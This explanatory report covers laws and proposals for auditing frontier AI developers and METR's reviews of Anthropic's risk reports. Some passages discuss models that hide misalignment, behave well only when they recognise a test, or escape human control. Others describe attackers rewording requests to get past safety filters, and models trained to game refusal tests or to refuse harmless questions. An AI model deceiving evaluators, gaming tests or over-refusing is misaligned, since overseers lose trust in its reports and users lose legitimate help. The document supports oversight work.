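Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, and the California Legislature records it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The final Senate vote was 37–0. Some accounts list the bill as failed, probably because it stalled in May 2025.

By then, little remained of the original bill. A hypothetical lawsuit illustrates the difference between the versions. Suppose a private verifier approves an AI model, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient is harmed and sues the developer.

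Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the claim by producing its certificate. Under the next version, the patient would have had to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care. The California Legislature's digests of successive versions show that the bill gave the developer no special protection when it returned in 2026. In July 2026, the Assembly committee added a much weaker provision, which became law. A court may now treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive.

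The law's wording is odd in two ways. It refers to an audit "performed in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but doesn't require the auditor to be a state-approved verifier. An audit by an unapproved auditor that followed the right standard might therefore be just as useful to a developer in court. The provision also covers the fact that an audit happened, whatever its result. If the auditor had warned that the model's safeguards against hacking were poor, the patient's lawyers, rather than the developer's, would want the jury to hear about the audit.

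The other big loss was the seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, a new body that would have written two tiers of standards under the June 2026 version. A minimum compliance standard would have covered the requirements of state law. An advanced safety standard would have been used to identify systems that substantially exceeded those requirements, and verifiers were to specialise in checking systems against this advanced standard. The commission's members would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, and the attorney general.

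The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It also pointed out that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or closer to regulation. The first objection seems fair, although a commission can hire staff and consult experts, as most regulators do. On 24 August, the bill's author removed the commission, along with the duty to develop either tier.

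### What the California law does

The Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become verifiers, which ones qualify, and how they can lose that status. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the first approvals could come a year or more later.

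An applicant must set out its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must then consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. The law does not require the agency to reject an applicant that fails one of these tests, but the agency could add that rule to its own criteria.

California's law allows a verifier to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Verifiers are also expected to avoid "operational or management dependence" on the company and to reach their conclusions free of its control, but the law does not list financial dependence alongside these. A verifier that earned 80 per cent of its income from one developer could apparently qualify if it satisfied the agency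 that the money did not affect its judgement.

Result-based fees are banned because a verifier that earned $2 million for a pass and $500,000 for a fail would have a strong reason to pass everyone. A verifier paid a flat fee of $1 million still has an incentive to pass a developer that will only hire it again next year after a pass. The law does not prohibit developers from rehiring on that basis.

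Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, starting at least 12 months after its approval. It must also report relevant changes to its funding and governance. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so Californians might not learn whether a developer had failed an assessment.

The agency must draw up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking account of factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier may hold details of a model's weaknesses that an attacker could use. The law sets no term after which verifiers must reapply, and it does not provide for inspections of their work. Unless the agency adds these, it may learn of bad audits mainly through complaints.

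Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to a news report by Ramos. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would also have set minimum standards for any AI audit carried out under a state statute.

A registry lets the state see who is working as an AI auditor, which makes it easier to trace a bad audit to whoever did it. Designation as a verifier under SB 813 is supposed to be harder to get than registration, because the agency must judge the auditor's expertise in assessing risk. An auditor could be registered without ever being designated, so a buyer who confused the two might trust a registered auditor too much.

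### Whether California acted too early

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, and that the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill for creating a standing body to write and update safety standards, which independent verifiers would then apply. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, liked that the state would set outcomes and experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

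Those two arguments were about the June version and no longer fit the law, because the amendments of 24 August removed both the standing body and the state's duty to develop standards. The remaining argument is that someone has to be able to tell a competent verifier from an incompetent one before a legislature can sensibly require developers to use verifiers, and that it may be better to start learning how while audits are still voluntary.

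The day after those amendments, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney to oppose the bill. It welcomed the removal of the commission but argued that a state scheme was still premature. It said California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should examine, so the state could not know what sort of auditor it wanted. It also argued that approving some verifiers now might favour whatever methods they used.

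The text of the law supports the association's more specific criticisms. It does not require a verifier to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognised body, or methods that someone else has validated. A state designation could still impress customers and courts. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes lawmakers as still learning about the pitfalls of AI audits, which partly supports the worry about haste.

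But the agency has more than a year to fill these gaps, and it can revise its criteria later. The industry's objections are also somewhat circular when taken together. The trade associations that opposed AB 1405, the bill to register auditors, complained that the field had no robust framework for governing auditors' conduct. When McNerney proposed to start building one, the Business Software Alliance objected that the field was too young and that California had not yet required any audits. These objections came from mostly different associations, and each is reasonable by itself, but if legislators accepted both, they could never start building a framework.

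The association also wanted California to rely on international standards. It noted that a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies had already published more than 20 AI-related standards. The law partly meets this request, since the agency must align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable". Relying on those standards entirely would bring back the "democratic deficit" that Hadfield and Clark describe, because standards committees would decide how much risk is acceptable without answering to voters.

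The association recommended that, instead of third-party audits, companies adopt risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. These programmes and assessments can be useful, and a good verifier would want to see them, but they cannot replace a verifier because outsiders would still have to take the company's word for the results.

TechNet, another technology trade association, was more worried that state schemes might impose conflicting requirements. This is a serious problem if each state requires its own audit of the same model. SB 813 does not require an audit, and it directs the agency to accept, where practicable, existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements. An Illinois compliance audit might therefore count for some purposes in California.

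### Connecticut's pilot and the confusion over Virginia

Connecticut's SB 5 takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It creates a pilot programme of up to five verifiers, and a developer can use a certificate from one of them as evidence in a lawsuit. Because the certificate has a role in court, SB 5 is closer to the first version of SB 813 than California's final law is. It still gives the developer much less than the original Californian defence would have, since the evidence may not persuade a jury.

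A programme this small could show how much an assessment costs, how long it takes, and whether developers are willing to open their records to a verifier. If the state had two verifiers assess the same system separately, it could also learn how often they disagree. The programme could not show whether certification prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and five verifiers with a few clients each would probably see none, even if their work was poor.

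Some accounts list Virginia among the states that have enacted licensing for verifiers, while others report only a study. The study looks more likely, because TechNet did not mention Virginia when it complained to the Assembly committee about similar but distinct schemes in other states. It named Connecticut's pilot and a proposal in Ohio, HB 628, although an enacted licensing law in Virginia would have been its best example. McNerney's and Newsom's offices also presented SB 813 as the first law of its kind, but this is weaker evidence because politicians are quick to claim a first.

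### What would make a developer want a certificate

A voluntary scheme works only if enough developers join it, and they have reason to join only if the certificate's benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A developer has to pay the verifier, take engineers away from other work to answer questions, and let outsiders see secrets that might leak. The verifier might also find something embarrassing.

Legal protection is the most direct reward, but its value depends on its strength. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment costs a developer $1 million a year in fees and staff time, and that the developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit over harm its model has caused. A strong defence, like the one in the first version of SB 813, might cut its chance of losing the suit from 50 to 10 per cent. This would save it an average of $2 million a year (1 per cent × 40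 per cent × $500 million), which is more than the assessment costs. If the certificate were only one piece of evidence, it might cut the chance of losing to just 45 per cent. The average saving would then be $250,000 a year, too little to justify the assessment for a developer that cared only about lawsuits.

The weaker version can also hurt the developer. If the verifier finds a serious flaw that the developer is slow to fix, victims' lawyers may be able to obtain the report. Suppose the chance of such a finding is 10 per cent, and it would raise the developer's chance of losing a lawsuit from 50 to 90 per cent. The average cost is then $200,000 a year, which cancels most of the benefit. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against having the assessment.

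California's provision may be worth even less to a developer than in this example. Evidence that a company took precautions is usually relevant to whether it was negligent, so a developer could probably have told a court about a careful outside audit without the new law, which mainly makes that argument easier.

The Business Software Alliance warned that companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits, because a jury told that audits were relevant could hold the lack of one against a company. It asked the legislature to rule this out expressly. The law does rule out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but a victim's lawyer could still cite the lack of an audit alongside other evidence. This pressure could be good for safety, because it gives developers a reason to join that the law otherwise lacks. It is also unpredictable, because it depends on how judges and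 juries treat a few vague words. The association was right that the law does not specify who "identifies" a standard, or how.

Stronger legal protection would attract more developers, but if a verifier wrongly approved a dangerous model, people harmed by the model would have less chance of compensation. The protection would also make each certificate more valuable, so developers would try harder to find a verifier willing to give them one.

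Other rewards do not have this drawback. Governments could buy AI systems only from certified developers, insurers could charge those developers less, and customers might prefer them. In theory, if certificates were cheap and buyers assumed that any developer without one had something to hide, nearly every developer that could pass would seek one.

The market rewards of a voluntary scheme are most likely to work where the buyer bears the risk, as when a hospital chooses software that reads X-rays. They are much less likely to work for catastrophic risks. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and a business choosing between two models has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. A voluntary scheme therefore rewards developers least for dealing with the risks that most concern supporters of frontier audits.

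It also lets developers select themselves, since those that expect to pass will apply and those that expect to fail can stay away. A developer can also withdraw after an unfavourable first review, and nothing in SB 813 would require it or the verifier to disclose this.

A compulsory audit avoids that problem. In Illinois, a large developer with poor controls has to hire an auditor just like its more careful rivals, and the attorney general can read the result. The state does not have to give up any of the victims' rights to attract developers. But a developer there only needs a signed report, so one that never wanted an audit may look for the cheapest or most agreeable auditor. In a voluntary scheme, a developer has some reason to prefer a demanding verifier, because a certificate that everybody can get will not impress a court or a customer.

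The two approaches could complement each other. A state that required audits could accept only auditors already approved under a voluntary scheme. Even without such a rule, a developer in Illinois might choose a verifier approved by California to show that it was taking the audit seriously.

### The European code

The European Union's approach is somewhere between the two. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused when it appeared. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it is obeying the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Companies that follow the code therefore gain an easier relationship with the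 regulator, but not protection from claims by victims.

Signatories must test their own models and, with two exceptions, also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them. The first exception applies if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the signatory looks for suitable evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

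The second exception makes sense while there are so few evaluators, since without it a model might be blocked just because they were all busy. But the developer sets the terms of the work. If it offers ten days, limited access and a low fee, good evaluators may well decline, and the developer can then report that it could not find any. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, would have to look at what the developer offered as well as whether anyone accepted.

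The code does not license evaluators. The developer decides whether an evaluator has the right expertise and security, and must justify its choice to the AI Office in its report on the model. That report must also include any available evaluator reports, subject to confidentiality. European officials can therefore compare the developer's conclusions with the evaluators' findings, which is more than SB 813 gives officials in California.

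An evaluation is also narrower than an audit. Outside evaluators might establish that a model can help a novice plan a cyberattack without learning whether managers had ignored the same finding from their own staff.

### AB 1 and evaluators chosen by the state

California may soon go much further. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) explains that the bill builds on SB 53, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold for reporting, and much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

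AB 1 applies its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because this test does not depend on revenue, it would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything, which both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would miss. The bill also lowers its model-size threshold to 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the federal bill's figure, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, assuming its technical problems get fixed.

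Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. An embedded evaluator's findings could therefore lead to action quickly, whereas an Illinois auditor's findings might remain in an annual report for months before anyone acted on them.

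Having the state assign evaluators removes one of the main weaknesses of the other regimes, which is that a developer can pick the most lenient candidate. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not cover who would pay the evaluators or who could dismiss them, which matters almost as much. If the developer paid an evaluator's employer directly and could request a replacement without giving reasons, the employer would soon learn which evaluators the developer liked. If the state paid and only the state could remove an evaluator, the developer would have much less influence, although an evaluator who spent years in the developer's offices might still grow sympathetic to its staff.

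In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require independent evaluation and either fund evaluators themselves or arrange a common pool of money, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer, as the Assembly committee describes. It also proposed that evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, stating whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether the developer had good reasons for any removals from the public version. This would give the public more information than Illinois's summaries do, and far more than SB 813.

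A second bill, SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Someone independent would have to verify the figures. This should be easier than judging whether a risk is acceptable, because a verifier can compare the figures with the company's records of what its computers were doing. Companies and verifiers would still disagree about categories. For example, a company might count a project that makes its models both safer and more capable as risk reduction.

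Newsweek notes that the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, could conflict with California's proposals. The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state audit obligations would threaten AB 1's evaluators more directly. SB 813 might survive either federal bill because it requires nothing of developers.

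## What a frontier AI audit examines and by what standards

The laws and bills described so far go into much more detail about who may audit a frontier developer than about what the auditor should look at. An auditor could try to answer any of four questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Did the developer follow its own safety framework? Most of the evidence is in records, such as release checklists, dated test results and minutes of meetings. Interviews help too, because staff know which steps people skip.
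- Are its capability tests accurate? The auditor needs the full results, access to the exact version of the model that the developer tested, and enough time and computing power to repeat some tests and try harder ones.
- Do its safeguards work? To find out, someone has to try to get round them on the system that customers actually use, and check the logs to see whether they were switched on all along.
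- Is the framework itself good enough? This takes an account of how a disaster might happen, a comparison with what other developers do, and a view about how much risk is acceptable.

### One claim, four questions

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether each new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time, the developer may release it only with filters that block at least 99 per cent of hacking requests. A new model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the developer announces that it is safe to release because the filters met the target.

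The developer does well on compliance. Its records show that it ran both tests before the release and that the right people signed off. The auditor notices that the developer trained the model for another week after testing it, but the framework does not forbid this.

The capability test is less reliable. The developer gave the model simple tools and an hour per attempt. When the auditor supplies better tools and a full day, the success rate rises to 60 per cent. The developer has still followed its framework, which already required filters at 20 per cent, but the model behind those filters is much more dangerous than anyone thought.

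The filters blocked 99 per cent of the hacking requests on a list that the developer's staff wrote. A real attacker would reword a request after each refusal. If each new wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances, although a developer that bans suspicious accounts might stop most attackers long before the hundredth attempt.

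Filters that pass a test may also not be running properly in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The disclosure made its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

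The developer's framework may be the weakest part. It covers only a model working alone, although a skilled hacker using the same model might do far more damage. It also doesn't cover theft, although someone who stole the model could run it without the filters.

A compliance auditor could give this developer a clean report even though its safety claim is close to worthless. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes how outsiders can check its members' capability tests and safeguards. Such checks would have caught the first two technical problems, but an auditor who did nothing else would still accept the framework without assessing it.

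This matters more because developers can rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that risks were under control. He also objected to a separate, weaker "compliance framework" that has no binding rules on internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right, since a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with old mistakes. But an auditor who checks only compliance can't tell whether a revision improved the framework or just made it easier to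 follow.

### How an auditor can examine the wrong thing

Even accurate findings about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor might examine the company's safest product and miss a riskier one, such as an internal research model with more permissions than the public version. After the audit, the developer might give the same model a new tool or relax a filter, which can make it much easier to misuse. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when software splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests. Finally, a company might protect its public product well but its stored models badly.

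These errors are a good reason to audit the whole company, but that is expensive, and no auditor can look at everything. Readers therefore need to know how thorough each audit was.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and accepts fewer claims without checking them. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

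AAL-1, or limited assurance, usually takes weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, and can switch some safeguards on and off. The auditor may also see the model's written reasoning, an organisation chart and limited other unpublished material. For everything else, the auditor relies on what the company says. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding would be useful, but it would not rule out a secret model, deception, or abilities that only a more skilled tester could bring out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, but they consider this figure very uncertain.

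METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, does roughly this kind of work. Before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR signed it off. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought, partly because of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When an auditor's tests cannot measure the full extent of a model's abilities, the auditor has to depend more on the company.

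AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor can remove every safeguard, read samples of training logs, see records of how the company used its computing power, and interview staff across several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. This should expose careless work, cherry-picked results, and gaps between written policy and practice. An auditor could conclude, for example, that the company's capability tests were reproducible and that it followed its rules for a particular release. But the auditor still assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that the company is not actively lying. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

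AAL-3, or high assurance, is closer to permanent supervision. Several accredited auditors would work with the company for years. They could examine any system or decision, inspect the inner workings of every model and watch major training runs as they happened. They could then state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The auditors would have to trust that their monitoring equipment worked and that at least one of them was honest and competent. The company could not pay them directly.

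AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for cases where the auditor expects the company to cheat and to spend heavily on it. Its methods are closer to arms control than to accounting, and include unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, chips that produce proof of what they have computed, and laboratory tests that destroy a sample of the chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion might succeed. They expect an audit at either of the two highest levels to cost several million dollars a year.

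In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

One obstacle to the higher levels is accounting for computing power. To show that a company has no secret model, an auditor has to know what all of its chips were doing, and the company could hide a training run by labelling it as customer traffic. Reliable records would have to come from systems that the company can't alter undetected, and these aren't ready for use at this scale. Developers are also reluctant to expose a model worth billions of dollars to outsiders, and tools that would let both sides keep their secrets have worked only on small systems not in commercial use. Finally, AAL-3 needs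 several accredited auditors and a body to inspect their work, and neither the accreditation nor the body exists yet for frontier AI.

Access has improved since then. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside human control, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By autumn, METR had also carried out a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

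Both projects went well beyond testing a public product, and they seem closest to AAL-2. A single assessment can't reach AAL-3, however much the auditor sees, because that level requires continuous monitoring and a full account of computing power. California's SB 27 would require monthly figures on computing power, which could be a small step towards such an account.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

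Anthropic now publishes regular reports in which it rates the catastrophic risk from its models and defends the rating at length. METR reviews parts of these reports. Its reviews are some of the closest things to a frontier AI audit so far, although no law requires them and METR does not certify anything.

The 186-page August 2026 report has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and possibly hides this. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. It supports this rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably prevent the worst harm from many of the remaining problems.

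The structure makes the argument easier to check, but the wording is vague. Anthropic supports the claim that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, each of which makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same flaw affects them all. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in several kinds of check at once. Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its analysis.

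In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

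Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even an outsider who had read all of that evidence carefully would have been too optimistic.

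How long the finding lasts also depends on why the reviewers agreed. It might still hold for a somewhat more capable model if safeguards kept the risk low, but each new model puts it in doubt if the risk was low because the models lacked ability. METR had already published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 seven weeks before this review of the July models came out.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, about Anthropic's February report. That report rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. Its finding about the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a sample of 16. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have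 disagreed from the report alone. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field of research.

That is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion in May about a model released in February. But an auditor whose approval was required before release would not have had the later evidence, and might have had to reject a model that turned out to be fine.

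METR returned to the same subject in November with greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with the overall rating that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR therefore doubted a finding that Anthropic's framework treats as important.

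More access also led to more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe in general terms what was missing, and tell readers that the missing evidence mattered. Even so, readers had to take most of the important evidence in this November assessment on trust, although they could see all the reviewers' reasoning in the much lighter October review.

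In each of these verdicts, METR thought that the company's overall conclusion was probably right but that something in the argument for it was wrong or uncertain. A certificate that records only a pass or a fail can't convey that, so a licensing regime meant to encourage this kind of honesty has to let auditors report their reservations alongside their conclusions.

### AEF-1 and what a standard has to settle

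Evaluators have begun to write common rules for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR, has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's access, independence and openness about the work. An evaluator could use it to turn down a job with too little access, and a government could refuse to count an evaluation that didn't meet it. AEF-1 does not specify which tests evaluators should run or what result is good enough.

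A full standard for audits would have to cover at least five things.

The first is the criteria. Two auditors can't reach comparable conclusions about whether safeguards are "adequate" unless someone has specified which attackers they should stop and how reliably. A public body should probably make that choice, for the reasons Hadfield and Clark give.

Access rules have to specify what auditors may see and what happens when a developer refuses. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors already do. If a developer won't show its incident records, the auditor should not write that there was no evidence of incidents. The developer also needs protection from leaks, so the auditor might read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on a computer that the developer monitors. But the auditor should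 run its tests where the developer can't watch them, because otherwise the developer could train its next model to pass.

An auditor can check only a small part of what a large developer does, so it matters how the sample is chosen. If an auditor picks 60 safety decisions at random and finds that the developer followed its rules in all of them, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the developer breaks them less than 5 per cent of the time. If the developer picks the 60, the auditor learns almost nothing about how often it breaks them. Random sampling is likely to miss rare but terrible decisions, so auditors should examine every release of a major model and sample only the routine work.

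Audit reports have to disclose their limits so that readers can decide how much weight to give the conclusions. METR's reviews are a good model because they begin by stating what METR saw, what the company could remove and whether it did so. The Mythos 5.1 summary also states that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they no longer do. A certificate with a fixed one-year term could remain valid for eleven months after the developer replaced the model. Under their proposal, a finding about filters might lapse as soon as the developer changes them, while one about how managers handle warnings might last a year. Brundage and colleagues would also check what changes quickly more often, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, extra reviews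 after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the product's day-to-day behaviour.

It makes sense to leave more of the testing itself to the auditor's judgement. A good tester changes tactics after seeing how a model responds. A standard that prescribed every attack in advance would prevent this and quickly go out of date. NIST, the US federal standards agency, planned a high-level standard for testing AI that would not prescribe particular methods, because the methods were changing too much.

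Governments are also trying to make evaluations more consistent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare. This would help a regulator that receives reports on many developers from several auditors.

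### Whether it is too early for standards

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that much of the talk about verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra says that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. For example, a company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on them.

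Cotra therefore proposes that outside investigators act more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could help write standards, and everyone could judge whether the investigators were any good.

The argument is convincing about loss of control, and the vague probabilities in Anthropic's report illustrate it well. It applies less to other parts of an audit. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to find out whether a developer ran a test before releasing a model, or whether its classifiers were running last March. An auditor could check those things now, while the research Cotra wants continues.

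Publishing the evidence is also hard, as Cotra acknowledges. The more an investigator sees, the more the company will want to keep secret, and METR's November assessment, published only six weeks after the essay, contained redactions. Letting a government body or a second evaluator read the full version would help catch bad auditors, but it would not give outside scientists the evidence they need to write better standards.

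### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City already requires audits against a narrow, precise standard. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

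The auditor's main task is simple arithmetic. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 120 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the "impact ratio" for women is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

Two auditors with the same data should calculate the same ratio, and a small firm can afford the calculation. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool unless someone successfully sues the employer under other laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score almost perfectly.

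Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. It generally applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrides it, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer could decide that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview and conclude that it needs no audit.

Two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in the United States, studied how this worked in practice. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked within the regime and concluded that it had failed to create effective auditing. Lobbying had helped to narrow the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and people in the field disagreed about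 who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems were, and auditors have an interest in asking for more access. But other evidence supports their account. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered.

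The city also had trouble telling which companies were complying. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that its staff had identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Frontier AI regulation would have some advantages over this. There are only a few frontier developers, and thresholds of computing power and revenue leave them less room to argue that a law doesn't cover them. But they could still use their discretion over what the audit covers. A developer might define "the system" as its chatbot and leave out the model that its own engineers use, or it might describe a much more capable model as a minor update that needs no new audit. Either the rules or the auditor must therefore set the scope.

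### Strict and loose standards

New York's experience shows that strict standards can fail as well as loose ones. Auditors could apply the city's formula perfectly and still miss most of what matters about a hiring tool. A similar rule for frontier AI might require developers to publish the share of harmful test requests that their models refuse. Developers would soon train models to refuse the kinds of request in the test. China's rule requiring 95 per cent refusals already gives them every reason to do so. Some of that training would make the models safer, but some would only make them better at recognising test questions or more likely to refuse harmless questions that resemble them.

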